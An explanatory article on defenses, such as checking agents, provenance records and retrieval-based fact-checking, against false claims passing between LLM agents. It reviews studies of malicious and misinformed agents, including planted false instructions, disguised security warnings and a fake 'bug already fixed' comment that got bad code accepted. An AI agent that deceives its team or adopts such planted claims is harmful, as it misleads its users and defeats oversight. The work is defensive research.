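# Verification and provenance defenses against false claims passed between language-model agents

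## What happens when one agent passes a false claim to another?

Verification and provenance defenses are methods that keep one AI agent's false statement from becoming a premise for later agents. An agent here is a large language model that has a role assigned by a developer, often has a memory and tools such as web search, and acts and sends messages on its own. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages to complete one task. On a weblog, Simon Willison quotes a shorter definition from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

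A typical small system does research. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes Anthropic's product, in which a lead agent analyzes the user's request, plans a strategy and launches sub-agents that search in parallel, while another agent handles citations. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team of 1,000 agents with a shared database, which reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but most of what agents tell each other, such as a date, a summary of a document or the news that a test passed, comes with no such check.

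The topology of a system is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. *Topology Matters* (2025) treats it as a directed graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow from one agent to another means the second sees the first's output. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, all messages between the outer agents go through one hub. In a tree, a lead agent directs sub-leads, which direct workers. In a full mesh, every agent sees every other agent's output, as in a group chat.

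### A false claim in a team of five

Suppose a town asks a team of agents in late 2026 whether its old dam needs an inspection. A lead agent plans the work, two search agents collect facts, a writer drafts the report and a reviewer reads the draft. One search agent finds a notice that engineers would inspect the dam in 2024 and reports that they did. The inspection never took place. The lead agent puts "inspected two years ago" in the outline. The writer infers that the risk is low and recommends waiting until 2029. The reviewer approves the draft because it agrees with the outline. The final recommendation does not mention 2024, so anyone who searched it for the original false sentence would find nothing.

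In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an agent as adopting a false claim if its output entails the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without the claim in its context. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), cascades start when agents treat their peers' output or retrieved text as premises. Repetition then adds social support, and shared memory can reintroduce an unverified claim later.

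Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, in six common software frameworks that each ran three or four agents. Every agent adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain, even though the teams included reviewers. Instructions carry more authority than messages from other agents, however. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, and the share of tasks whose final product contained the claim (the paper's attack success rate, which other papers define differently) was near zero in almost every setting. When they phrased the same kind of claim as a routine instruction or a security warning, the share rose to between 77% and 100% in five of the six frameworks. These results suggest that agents stop many crude falsehoods unaided, but that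 defenses have to deal with false claims that fit the task.

### Three sources of false claims

A faulty agent is any agent that passes on false claims, which can happen in three ways. First, the agent may make an honest error, like the search agent that misread the notice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes current agents as susceptible to confabulation (inventing plausible detail) and warns that harmless quirks of single agents might compound across a group. Second, a benign agent may have read something false. If the town's website had wrongly listed the inspection as complete, a careful search agent would have sent the same report. Third, the agent may be malicious, meaning that an attacker controls it or has instructed it to mislead.

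This division follows the sender's situation. Security surveys often group threats differently. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates flaws inside the agent, attacks by outsiders, and threats that arise from feedback between an agent and its surroundings. The sender's situation matters when choosing a defense because it affects whether agents are likely to make the same errors. Slips by different agents may be independent, and comparing several answers then helps. Two search agents that read the same false page will agree with each other and both be wrong. A malicious agent can adapt its story and tell the writer and the reviewer different things.

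The receiver, though, can't tell from the message which of the three cases applies, because "engineers inspected the dam in 2024" reads the same in all of them. It often doesn't have the evidence behind the message either, because the work was divided so that the receiver wouldn't have to read that evidence.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, adapted 120 short stories in which an object moves from place to place. They showed each of five agents only part of the action, so the team had to pool testimony to work out where the object ended up. Two agents saw the last move, and one of them was the designated deceiver. When everyone was honest, at least three of the other four agents settled on the true location in 72.5% of runs. When the deceiver gave a false account, this fell to 14.17%. The honest witness's account also reached the group, and the others referred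 to the two accounts at similar rates. But by the last of three discussion rounds, 70.7% of the statements from the three agents who had not seen the last move endorsed the false location, against 25.4% for the true one. The teams ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with little or no reasoning effort. Grok-4.5 did best of the three when all the agents were honest and worst when one lied.

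In a further test on GPT-5.5, the deceiver gave one false account and left before the discussion, but the honest agents kept repeating the account. The share of runs in which they reached the truth was 47 percentage points lower than when the same agent left without giving any account. Every agent repeating the account during that discussion was sincere, so a search for liars would have found none. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar but longer loop in which honest agents accept a fabricated claim, remember it and publish it again, and other agents later find it through search and treat it as evidence.

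Having outside observers review a discussion helps only partly. Yan and colleagues gave the record of the discussions to three observers who had no evidence of their own. The observers reached the truth in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants. They accepted the false location less often, in 18 runs compared with 51, mostly because they withheld judgment.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied a sincere but misinformed agent by having one of three agents read a false passage before a debate. When the other agents disagreed with the misinformed agent, they switched to its false answer no more often than they switched to the answer of any other agent they disagreed with. They adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. Speaking order carries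 no information about who is right, which suggests that the agents were reacting partly to irrelevant features of the conversation.

### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues describe the process with an epidemic model that follows one false claim through a fixed topology, round by round. In the model, sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. Coverage is the average of these probabilities over all agents, and the team has reached a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen level for several rounds.

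Two parameters drive the model. Beta (β) is the probability that a claim in one neighbor's output leads the reader to adopt it in the next round. Delta (δ) is the rate of recovery, the probability per round that an agent drops the claim, whether because it corrects itself, checks a source or simply forgets. The update rule is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t), where fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t)).

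The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that did not hold the claim and now adopts it from a neighbor. The product, taken over the neighbors whose output agent i reads, is the probability that none of them passes the claim on, so f is the probability that at least one does. The rule assumes that neighbors act independently and that one neighbor passing the claim on is enough for agent i to adopt it.

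While the claim is still rare, f is close to β times the sum of the neighbors' probabilities, and the rule becomes linear. How the claim spreads then depends on the spectral radius of the communication graph. If every agent starts with the number 1, and at each step every agent's number is replaced by the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, the spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per step in the long run. Formally, it is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. If every agent reads exactly k others, each step multiplies every number by k, so the spectral radius is k. In a full mesh of five agents, each reads four others, so the spectral radius is 4.

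Each round multiplies the claim's probability by about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius. The probability grows if this factor exceeds 1, that is, if βρ > δ.

Suppose the five-agent mesh has a recovery rate of 0.40 and every agent starts with a 0.02 probability of holding the claim. If β is 0.05, then βρ is 0.20, which is below the recovery rate. The probability is multiplied by 0.80 each round and falls below 0.007 after five rounds. If β is 0.20, then βρ is 0.80, twice the recovery rate, and the factor per round is 1.40. After five rounds, the linear approximation gives a probability of about 0.11, more than five times the starting value. Under the full rule, growth slows as fewer unconvinced agents remain, and coverage levels off near 0.43. The threshold therefore shows whether the claim spreads or declines at first, but not how much damage it finally does.

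Xie and colleagues tested whether real agents behave this way by running teams of five agents for five rounds, twenty times per topology. They then chose the β and δ that best matched the observed spread. The table shows three of their topologies, with the spectral radius calculated from the links.

| Topology (five agents) | Spectral radius ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
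| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 0.98 |

The agents in these runs spread a random, meaningless codeword, so the fits measure how readily agents copy text and provide little evidence of how readily they believe a falsehood. The curves matched the runs closely, with a typical error of 0.03 to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 coverage scale. The typical error was about 0.17 on logs of attacks with real false claims.

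The criterion's main weakness shows in a one-way chain, where nothing returns to an earlier agent. The numbers in the exercise above therefore reach zero after five steps, and the spectral radius is zero. By the criterion, an error should die out at any positive recovery rate, but the codeword reached 92% coverage because each agent passed it on before it could fade. The criterion has the same weakness for every topology without loops, including one-way trees and the pipeline that carried the dam report. For a chain, the useful quantity is the product of the claim's chances of surviving each handover.

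A single number for the whole graph also doesn't show where an error does the most harm. When Xie and colleagues placed an error at the hub of two star-shaped frameworks, it spread to all agents in both. The same error placed at an outer agent led to infection rates of 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. They call their criterion a heuristic for early analysis and offer no guarantee for deployment.

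### What a defense can change

Despite its limits, the model suggests three ways to stop a false claim's early growth. In the growing case above, where β is 0.20 and δ is 0.40, a defense could lower β below 0.10, raise δ above 0.80, or remove enough links to bring the spectral radius below 2. Xie and colleagues apply this scheme only to their own defense, a layer that screens each message against a graph of earlier claims. It aims to lower β and raise δ without changing the links. Applying the scheme to the other defenses is our interpretation, and some of them fit it loosely.

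When Xie and colleagues switched on that layer in a star-shaped team, the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The fitted δ also fell, from 0.08 to zero, and by the criterion the team was still above the threshold. The claim stayed rare because it spread slowly and the task lasted only a few rounds. A defense can therefore be useful in short tasks even if it never brings the team below the threshold.

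Graph methods look for a suspicious agent in the pattern of messages and then prune it, cutting its links so that its messages no longer reach others. A designer can also choose a sparser topology from the start. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that unsupported claims spread least in rings and most in networks with a few heavily connected hubs, even more than in full meshes. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave six copies of grok-4.3 progressively more links. The average number of immediate neighbors that accepted a planted error rose from 0.667 with two links per agent to 1.667 with five. The share of exposed neighbors that accepted it stayed at one third, so the extra links did harm only by exposing more agents. That constant share came from the experiment's design, since the experimenters displayed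 a reliability score for each source and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions.

Removing links also gives each agent fewer second opinions. Niu and colleagues calculate that in a network of 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, an agent needs links to 16 others before a majority vote among them and itself is right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes independent errors, so agents built on the same model would probably need more links. In Niu and colleagues' model, adding or removing links does not change the threshold if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers.

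Any defense that acts after an agent has accepted a false claim aims at recovery, for example by tracing a conclusion back to a bad source and withdrawing that conclusion. The speed of recovery matters. In a staged software workflow, Xie and colleagues counted 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when a correction came at step two and 3.9 when it came at step six, because by then later work had built on the error. Niu and colleagues add that an agent can lose a correction from its context and become open to the same claim again, which δ does not capture.

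Voting rules that tolerate faulty members fit the scheme least well. They require several agents to agree before the group accepts a claim, which contradicts the model's assumption that one persuasive neighbor is enough.

Most of the remaining defenses target adoption. A trust score is a number that sets how much weight an agent's statements receive, so it amounts to a separate β for each sender. A provenance record is attached to a claim and lists its source, its evidence and the agents it passed through, which gives the receiver grounds to refuse the claim. An attestation is another party's signed record that an event happened, and it does the same for claims about an agent's own actions. A checking agent tests other agents' claims. It can stop a false message before anyone reads it, or rectify the message by replacing the false part and letting the rest through. The simplest checking agent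 can test a claim only against the knowledge already in its own model.

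## Can a checking agent catch false claims from what its model already knows?

A checking agent with no documents or tools can still draw on facts its model learned in training. It may spot a bug in a program or a wrong date for a famous battle. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested two early forms of such checking, the Challenger and the Inspector, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*.

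The Challenger is an extra passage in each agent's role description that lets the agent question the work it receives. Many agents only carry out their assigned step, even when they have enough knowledge to recognize that the input is wrong. In most teams, all agents run on the same model, so a tester usually has the same programming knowledge as the coder. The Inspector is a separate agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds before passing the message on.

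The researchers made an agent faulty either by rewriting its role description so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages. In one test, an analyst, a coder and a tester worked through 164 short programming problems. The team solved 76.2% of them when no agent was faulty and 43.3% when the coder's role description was rewritten. With the Challenger, the team solved 70.7%; with the Inspector, 74.4%; and with both, 75.0%. Using both therefore recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 percentage points lost, which is the paper's headline figure of 96.4%. When the researchers inserted mistakes into messages instead, using both raised the result from 40.9% to 73.8%.

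Programs are a favorable case because the message contains nearly everything the checker needs to spot an error, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number. Even so, Huang and colleagues found that a comment falsely stating that someone had already fixed the bug could get faulty code accepted in all six systems they studied. Checkers of this kind also seem to do best with errors that stand out. When the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three systems produced better results because the errors became noticeable enough for other agents to ask for corrections.

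### Choosing which messages to check

An Inspector reads everything, so it needs more computation as a team grows. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a defense that places a correcting agent on selected links and can move it to other links after each round. ARGUS works with existing models and needs no training.

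Before the first round there are no messages to judge, so ARGUS chooses links by their place in the topology. It uses edge betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest routes between agents run through a link:

score(e) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ σᵢⱼ(e) / σᵢⱼ

Here σᵢⱼ is the number of shortest routes from agent i to agent j, σᵢⱼ(e) is the number of those routes that use link e, and N is a normalizing constant.

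In the team that reported on the dam, the links that carry findings forward run from each search agent to the lead agent, from the lead to the writer, and from the writer to the reviewer. These links form at most one route between any two agents, so a link's score before normalizing is the number of routes that include it. The link from a search agent to the lead is on three routes, because that agent's findings travel to the lead, the writer and the reviewer. The link from the lead to the writer is on six, and the link from the writer to the reviewer is on four. If ARGUS could monitor only one link, it would monitor the one from the lead to the writer, where the claim "inspected two years ago" passed.

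In larger teams, all the checking could go to links from a few central agents. ARGUS therefore first picks each agent's highest-scoring outgoing link. It then fills its allowance from these and the highest-scoring remaining links.

### Correcting a message and guessing its purpose

When a message crosses a watched link, the correcting agent checks each sentence for false assertions, contradictions, breaches of common sense and vague wording. It compares suspicious sentences with its model's own knowledge. If it finds a serious conflict, it rewrites the message to explain what was wrong and why, keeping the useful parts and matching the tone of the conversation. Li and colleagues call this persuasive rectification. It aims to change what the next agent concludes, which simply labeling the claim "false" might not do.

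The correcting agent also guesses what conclusion the false claims are meant to promote. For the dam, it might record the goal as "the town can postpone the inspection". In the next round, ARGUS looks for other sentences that support the same conclusion. It converts each sentence and each guessed goal into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then averages each sentence's similarity to all the goals, counting averages below a threshold as zero. A link's relevance is the highest average among the sentences sent over it.

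ARGUS then scores every link again, with a weight of 0.6 on relevance, 0.2 on how much traffic the link carried and 0.2 on its place in the topology. For example, a central link with scores of 0 for relevance, 0.5 for traffic and 0.9 for topology would total 0.28. A link at the edge of the team with scores of 0.8 for relevance, 0.5 for traffic and 0.2 for topology would total 0.62, so ARGUS would move its monitoring to the edge link.

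This step fits a malicious agent better than a sincere one. The search agent that misread the notice had no goal, although its mistake did favor one conclusion. In a review of the paper, the blogger chipkkang9 (2026) notes that the correcting agent guessed the goal most accurately when an attacker had written it into an agent's instructions. It was less accurate when the falsehood came from a document or a tool, probably because the goal was then only implicit.

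### Results on MisinfoTask

Many earlier studies tested defenses on plain question answering, which gives a team of agents little to divide up. Li and colleagues built MisinfoTask, a dataset of 108 realistic tasks in which agents have to plan, use tools and combine their results. The tasks cover conceptual reasoning (28), fact-checking (20), following procedures (29), interpreting formal languages (17) and logical analysis (14). Each task comes with a misleading goal, four to eight plausible but false arguments for it, the true facts, and a reference workflow. One example in chipkkang9's review is the claim that wind power needs far more land than every other renewable source, which an agent planning an energy strategy could easily take as a premise.

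The false arguments entered a team through an agent's instructions, a shared collection of documents, or the output of a tool. The teams ran for five rounds on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Gemini-2.0-flash, all now old models. GPT-4o judged whether the final output completed the task and how far it served the misleading goal, on a 10-point scale. Without a defense, the attacks cut the task success rate from 87.47% to 67.70% and raised the average misinformation score from 1.28 to about 4.71.

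ARGUS lowered the misinformation score by 28.18% when the falsehood came through instructions, 20.38% when it came through documents and 35.95% when it came through a tool. The overall reduction in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper is about 28.17%, the mean of these three figures. The reduction may be smallest for documents because several agents can retrieve the same false text, and correcting one message doesn't remove that text from the document.

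Li and colleagues also report that task success under attack improved by about 10.33 percentage points, from 67.70% to about 78.03% averaged over the four models. Defended teams still did clearly worse than unattacked teams.

More encouragingly, the misinformation score fell from round to round in teams with ARGUS, while it rose in undefended teams. ARGUS also helped when agents were connected in a chain, a circle, a star, a full mesh or a topology that a planning agent chose.

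### Giving the checker the true answer

Li and colleagues removed parts of ARGUS one at a time to see which mattered, using teams that ran on DeepSeek-V3. In another version, they gave the correcting agent the true facts. The table shows the misinformation score for each route, where lower is better.

| Version | Instructions | Documents | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.88 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
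| Full ARGUS | 3.50 | 3.93 | 2.77 |
| Without moving the watch | 4.55 | 4.56 | 3.80 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 3.90 | 4.15 | 2.98 |
| Without correction over several rounds | 4.63 | 4.61 | 3.88 |
| With the true facts supplied | 3.32 | 3.77 | 2.54 |

The true facts helped little. For falsehoods in an agent's instructions, they lowered the score only from 3.50 to 3.32, and the team completed 85 of 108 tasks instead of 82. For falsehoods in documents and tools, the team completed four and five more tasks, respectively. Differences this small could be partly due to chance.

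One reason is that Li and colleagues chose false arguments that contradict what the model already knows, which is how they define misinformation. The correcting agent therefore knew most of the true answers before anyone supplied them. The result can't show that knowledge matters little in general, because the experiment left out cases where the checker lacks it.

Knowing the truth is not enough, since the correcting agent still left a score of 3.32 when it had the facts, compared with an average of 1.28 in teams without an attack. The checker may fail to notice that a smoothly worded sentence conflicts with what it knows. The receiving agent may read the correction and keep its old view, or an agent with altered instructions may repeat the falsehood in every round. The last explanation fits the large loss when ARGUS could not correct over several rounds. On these tasks, much of the difficulty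 seems to be getting agents to notice a correction and keep it.

Changing which links the correcting agent watched mattered far more than the true facts did. Keeping the watched links fixed raised the score for falsehoods in instructions from 3.50 to 4.55 and removed most of the benefit on the other two routes as well, probably because a correcting agent can't help with a falsehood that travels over a link it isn't watching.

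### Adding up suspicion, sentence by sentence

ARGUS decides how to treat a message. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a four-step defense that uses sentence checks to decide how to treat both the message and the agent that sent it.

1. After each round of discussion, STAR splits every agent's response into sentences. A checking agent reads a whole response in one call and marks each sentence as correct or false, with a confidence between 0 and 1. For each false sentence it also writes a short account of the error and a correct statement.
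2. STAR adds up the confidences of the false sentences. The sum is the agent's suspicion score for that round.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, which Luo and colleagues set at 0.3, STAR puts the corrections into the response before other agents read it. The text shows both the error and the correction, to put readers on guard against similar claims from other agents.
4. At the end, the agents vote on the answer, and STAR leaves out the votes of the suspects.

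The suspicion score of agent i is Ωᵢ = Σₘ 1(zᵢₘ = 0) · ρᵢₘ, where the verdict zᵢₘ is 0 if the checker marked sentence m as false, and ρᵢₘ is the checker's confidence. The factor 1(·) is 1 for sentences marked false and 0 for all others.

Suppose the writer in the dam team sends a message of four sentences, and the checker returns the following verdicts.

| Sentence | Verdict | Confidence | Added to score |
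|---|---|---|---|
| The dam consists of compacted earth. | Correct | 0.90 | 0 |
| Earth dams rarely leak in their first fifty years. | False | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Engineers usually inspect such dams every few years. | Correct | 0.85 | 0 |
| A dam that passes one inspection is safe for a decade. | False | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The score is 0.45, so the writer becomes a suspect. Neither false sentence would have been enough alone. Confidence in the correct sentences doesn't count toward the score, so they can't offset the false ones.

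Summing has a clear advantage over averaging because an agent can't dilute one falsehood with true sentences, and Luo and colleagues designed the score for agents whose messages are mostly correct. However, STAR does not divide the sum by the length of the message, so an agent that explains its reasoning in full is more likely to lose its vote than one that gives only an answer. If a checker wrongly marked one true sentence in twenty as false, independently each time and always with a confidence of 0.4, an honest message of three sentences would cross the threshold about 14% of the time, and an honest message of twenty sentences about 64% of the time.

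Luo and colleagues publish a case in which a checker only narrowly caught a false argument. The question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at the stadium. The right answer was "concert", but a malicious agent argued for "building". The agent claimed first that the band needed electricity because the building requires power for the lights, sound and stage effects, then that the building could not support a modern concert without electricity, and finally that the most fundamental condition for the event was the building's reliance on electricity. The checker marked the first two sentences as correct, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and the third as false, with a confidence of only 0.40.

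The suspicion score was therefore 0.40, just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the message would have gone through unchanged. Luo and colleagues attribute the low score to a known tendency of language models to be overconfident when they confirm truths and hesitant when they identify falsehoods. A low threshold compensates for this, but then one hesitant verdict is enough to make an honest agent a suspect. The checker also passed the first sentence with almost no doubt, although it already contained the misleading step from the needs of the concert to the needs of the building.

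In the main tests, teams of five agents, two of them malicious, answered questions on general knowledge, common sense and logic. Compared with no defense, STAR raised the task success rate by an average of 36.76 percentage points and used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It identified more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but that figure does not measure how often it flagged honest agents. STAR could name up to three suspects per round, one more than the number of malicious agents, so the limit still allowed it to flag an honest agent.

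The gains also depended on the kind of question. In these tests, Luo and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of questions on which the team gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer. With GPT-5-Nano and malicious agents that worked separately, STAR reduced this rate from 43.75% to 15.00% on general knowledge questions and from 78.50% to 42.00% on logic puzzles. The rate may have stayed high on logic puzzles partly because STAR checks facts sentence by sentence, and a bad argument can consist entirely of true sentences.

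### Errors that the checker shares

In the tests of ARGUS and STAR, the falsehoods came from an attacker. A model working normally would have rejected many of them, so a second copy of the same model is a useful checker. It is less useful against errors the model makes without an attacker, because the model has already failed to reject those once.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Each model checked wrong answers from six models, including itself, in a new conversation that did not reveal the source. The analysis adjusted for how readily each checker accepted answers and how easily each model's errors were accepted. The odds that a checker accepted a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the same model had produced it. The gap in knowledge or reasoning that caused the error probably also kept the checker from detecting it. Knowing the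 source can't explain the result, because the checkers weren't told it.

Using a different model for the checker should therefore help, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checking models with 15 answering models and found that wrong answers from stronger models were harder to catch. Weak models often contradict themselves, which gives a checker something to notice. A strong model that misses a case early tends to build a consistent argument on the mistake. Huang and colleagues likewise saw that obvious errors in programs prompted corrections. As agents improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but checkers may accept a larger share of those that remain.

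### Facts that the model never learned

However carefully an agent checks, it can't use its model's knowledge to verify a fact that was never in the training data. A newer model has more knowledge than the ones in these experiments, but that knowledge can't include events after its training ended, a company's private files, or facts that appeared only in obscure local records. chipkkang9 gives current regulations, the day's market data, breaking news and internal company documents as examples. Li and colleagues limit ARGUS to falsehoods that conflict with a model's existing knowledge, and Luo and colleagues name outside knowledge as a future addition to STAR.

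Much of what agents tell each other, including reports on their own work, is information that a checker's model could not already know. STAR instructs its checker not to mark a sentence as false merely because it refers to other agents' responses that the checker cannot see. This rule is sensible because honest agents would otherwise come under suspicion whenever they cited another agent, but it also means that a false report of another agent's findings can pass.

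STAR's checker must also choose between "correct" and "false", with no option for "unknown". Suppose it reads that engineers inspected the town's dam in 2024. If it answers "correct" with a confidence of 0.5, the sentence adds nothing to the suspicion score and goes through. If it answers "false" with the same confidence, STAR flags the agent and writes a correction without evidence.

A wrong correction may do more harm than a missed error. The Inspector, ARGUS and STAR all rewrite messages, and chipkkang9 warns that a correcting agent with outdated knowledge may confidently replace a true statement with a false one. Downstream agents then receive the mistake from the component meant to protect them. If the dam's engineers had inspected it after the checker's training ended, the checker might "correct" a truthful search agent. If the training data included the notice announcing the 2024 inspection,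 the checker might instead confirm the search agent's error. It would have to look for the engineers' report to settle the question.

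## What does checking against outside sources add?

A retrieval-based checker searches the web, a database or a private collection for documents, such as the engineers' report, before it judges a claim. It then compares what it finds with each statement in the message. This lets it test facts that its model never learned, as long as they are recorded somewhere it can search.

### From message to verdict

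Suppose the search agent writes, "The dam dates from 1962, and engineers inspected it in 2024." The first half is true and the second is false.

The checker first splits the message into claims it can test separately, because a search for the whole sentence might return pages about the dam's construction and nothing about inspections. *SUCEA* (2025), a fact-checking method for deceptively worded claims, also rewrites each part so that it makes sense alone, which here would mean replacing "it" with the name of the dam.

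The checker then writes search queries, and the full claim is often a poor one. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), searching with the whole sentence found no paper for 83 of 85 claims about atomic nuclei, so the researchers searched for the name of the nucleus and a few keywords instead. For the dam, the checker should search for "inspection postponed" as well as "inspection report 2024". If it looks only for confirmation, it may stop at the notice that announced the inspection.

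Next, the checker retrieves documents, picks out the relevant passages and judges each claim.

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam dates from 1962. | A county register gives 1962. | Supported | Pass |
| Engineers inspected the dam in 2024. | Council minutes record that the engineers canceled. | Contradicted | Correct |
| The same claim, if the search misses the minutes | A notice announces a planned inspection. | Undecided | Hold, or pass with a warning |

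Xie and colleagues' message-screening layer acts on each claim's verdict separately. If the evidence contradicts a claim, the layer holds the message and returns it to the sender with that evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes any claim that is still contradicted and forwards undecided ones with a warning. The lead agent would then receive the construction date without the false inspection claim. If the layer gave the whole sentence a single verdict, it would have to reject the correct date or accept the false claim along with it.

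Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues let the layer detect false claims but not block them, the planted claim stayed out of the final product in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% without a defense.

### A pipeline of four agents

In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025) divide this procedure among four agents. The first splits a claim into simple logical statements and drops opinions, which no document could settle. For example, it splits a sentence about a sumo wrestler's match-fixing and career into four statements, one each for his occupation, the offense, the year his career began and the year it ended. The second agent writes several search queries for each statement. The third runs them through Google, discards results from publishers with poor reliability ratings and reads the full text of the best remaining source. The fourth weighs the evidence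 and answers "supported" or "not supported".

The researchers tested the pipeline with GPT-4o-mini on 100 claims from each of three datasets. HoVER and FEVEROUS contain claims based on Wikipedia, and SciFact-Open contains scientific claims. The table compares the pipeline with GPT-4o-mini alone, answering from its own knowledge. Scores are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights performance on true and false claims equally.

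| Type of claim | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Four-agent pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVER, two linked facts | 0.521 | 0.540 | 0.600 |
| HoVER, three linked facts | 0.449 | 0.466 | 0.617 |
| HoVER, four linked facts | 0.419 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| FEVEROUS, numerical | 0.465 | 0.496 | 0.548 |
| FEVEROUS, several steps | 0.502 | 0.609 | 0.601 |
| FEVEROUS, text and tables | 0.591 | 0.618 | 0.681 |
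| SciFact-Open | 0.497 | 0.634 | 0.770 |

The pipeline scored 0.62 on average, compared with 0.49 for direct answers and 0.54 for step-by-step reasoning. Searching helped, but some of the gain over direct answers probably came from working through the claim in steps. On claims that linked four facts, the pipeline was almost no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.5 on these balanced samples.

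The number of queries also affected the score. Using three queries per statement instead of one raised the score on SciFact-Open from 0.462 to 0.770. On the HoVER claims with two linked facts, using five instead of three lowered the score from 0.600 to 0.538, probably because the extra queries brought in irrelevant pages.

### MERMAID and stored evidence

The four-agent pipeline keeps no evidence from one claim to the next. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. One agent breaks a claim into subjects, relations and objects. A second agent alternates between reasoning and searching for up to five steps, so each query can build on earlier results. The system then stores the useful passages under the names of the people, places and things in the claim. When a later claim mentions one of those names, the second agent receives the stored passages before it starts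 searching. A checker that had already found the county register could reuse it for a question about the dam's height.

Stored evidence reduces searches more clearly than it improves scores. With GPT-5-mini, it cut tool calls across five datasets from 1,840 to 948 and raised macro-F1 on each by 0.02 to 0.06. Cao and colleagues compared MERMAID on three datasets with FIRE, an earlier system that also searches repeatedly. When both ran on GPT-4o, MERMAID scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher.

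Evidence that one model finds can also help another. Cao and colleagues gave the passages that GPT-5-mini had collected to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and turned off Llama's search tools. Llama's score rose from 0.54 to 0.65. However, GPT-5-mini had collected the passages while checking the same set of claims, so this test doesn't show how useful they would be for new claims.

A checker also needs to be capable enough to use what it finds. Cao and colleagues saw Llama models repeat searches until the results crowded their context, then give wrong verdicts even though they had retrieved the right evidence.

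### Tests on messages between agents

Both systems were built to check claims from outside a team, such as statements based on Wikipedia or answers from a chatbot. Few experiments have used a retrieval-based checker to test messages from fellow agents. Xie and colleagues ran the most informative one, which tested their layer in three modes. In every mode, the layer compares new claims with claims it has already confirmed. The modes differ in which of the remaining, uncertain claims it checks against outside evidence.

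| Mode | Uncertain claims checked | Safe completion | Tokens per safe completion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | None | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | Those from influential agents | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | All | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

Safe completion is the share of tasks that ended with a usable product free of the planted claim. Agents that only reviewed their own messages reached 32% safe completion. Most of the improvement therefore came without outside evidence, which added five percentage points and nearly tripled the number of tokens used.

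The average combines attacks with very different results. In a star-shaped team, safe completion rose from 58.3% in Speed mode to 85.0% in Strict mode when the false claim was phrased as a routine instruction, but it was 76.7% in all three modes when the claim was phrased as a security warning. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves, so a checker that has to search the open web may do worse.

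*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a stricter design for teams of agents that write software. The design extracts claims from an upstream agent's message and keeps only those that trusted evidence supports. It then writes a new message from the trusted values, so none of the original wording reaches the next agent. It drops any claim that has no evidence or only partly matching evidence, even if the claim is true.

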